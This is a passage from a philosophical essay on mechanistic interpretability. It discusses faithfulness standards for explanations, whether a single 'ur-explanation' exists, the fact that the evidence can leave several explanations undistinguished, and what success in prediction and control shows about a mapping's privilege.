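Some researchers want explanations to do more than succeed at prediction and control. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if the intermediate values it gives for each layer also closely match the network's activations. They hold that a trained network contains a single "ur-explanation", an ideal account of its behaviour in terms of its own learned structure, and that researchers should try to recover it.

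Unlike Dennett's standard, this one gives researchers something to be right about. But whether values "closely match" depends on how one compares an algorithm's variables with activations. The two-step algorithm matches the one-step circuit perfectly, but only after the alignment map is applied. The standard therefore requires deciding in advance which maps are allowed. It also concerns numbers and their causes, so a model whose parts were numbered instead of labelled with meanings could meet it. To address content, Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn to Harding's conditions of information, use and possible misrepresentation, which require a specified task.

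They also accept that the best explanation depends on who wants it. Someone who must guarantee a critical system's safety needs a more precise account than someone who wants to steer a chatbot, and people understand explanations through concepts they already have. These differences are consistent with a single ur-explanation, just as a walker and a surveyor can use different maps of the same hill. The rival algorithms for XOR are harder to reconcile with a single ur-explanation, because some of them disagreed about the steps at the same level of detail.

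Another approach is to leave the choice of explanation open and report which explanations the evidence cannot tell apart. Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers do this, and that they also state which quantity they are estimating and which interventions they have in mind. They compare the problem to telling apart two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, what researchers can find in a network depends on the tools they use.

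The sparse shift autoencoder learns from pairs of texts that differ in some unknown set of concepts. Under certain assumptions, it provably recovers the concepts that vary. If a text's sentiment sometimes changes while its topic stays the same, the method can separate the two. If they always change together in the data, it cannot, and a researcher who labels the result "sentiment" goes beyond the evidence. The network's activations would not reveal the mistake, but readers could see the risk if the researcher described how the texts varied.

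Researchers might honestly report that adding the formality vector leaves two models with a certain formality score on 100 prompts, and that the score doesn't distinguish the vector from vectors with random additions. This is less exciting than calling the vector "the formality direction", but it shows other researchers what to test next. Such disclosure makes it much harder to present a choice between mappings as a discovery, though it doesn't make any mapping better than its rivals.

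### The kinds of privilege that success supports

If "privileged" means that a mapping predicts or controls best, then success in prediction or control is the right evidence. The ranking of mappings holds only for a given purpose and tolerance for error, as the bit counts for "horse" showed. A mapping can also be best for prediction but useless for control, like the barometer.

Success in prediction and control is weaker evidence that a mapping is the only one that passes the tests. Researchers have to look for other mappings that also pass, and in small networks where Méloux and colleagues could search exhaustively, they usually found many. An additional assumption such as sparsity may leave only one, but the case for its uniqueness then depends on how well justified that assumption is.

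The evidence more strongly supports the claim that a mapping follows the network's own divisions. If a mapping keeps working on new inputs, under new interventions and after further training, the simplest explanation is usually that it corresponds to something the network uses. In the example with two circuits, the new output unit failed because the one-step circuit lacked a convenient record of the second pair, which is a fact about the circuit, not about anyone's interests. This kind of inference can be wrong, as can any inference about a hidden mechanism.

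Success in prediction and control does not by itself show that a label matches a natural division in the world. A label such as "car" may predict well because cars have a lot in common, or because people drew the pictures, chose the training labels and wrote the tests. Success in settings that people did not arrange would be better evidence. Success also does not show that the label we find easiest to state is privileged, except where a short label also predicts well.

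Success in prediction and control does not establish that a network's state has a truth condition. A researcher who calls it an error when a horse feature fires on a cow at night needs a standard for error, and correct predictions about the network do not provide one. They can show that the network treats the cow as a horse, and that more training of a certain kind would stop it. Whether that is enough to make the firing false depends on what else content requires.
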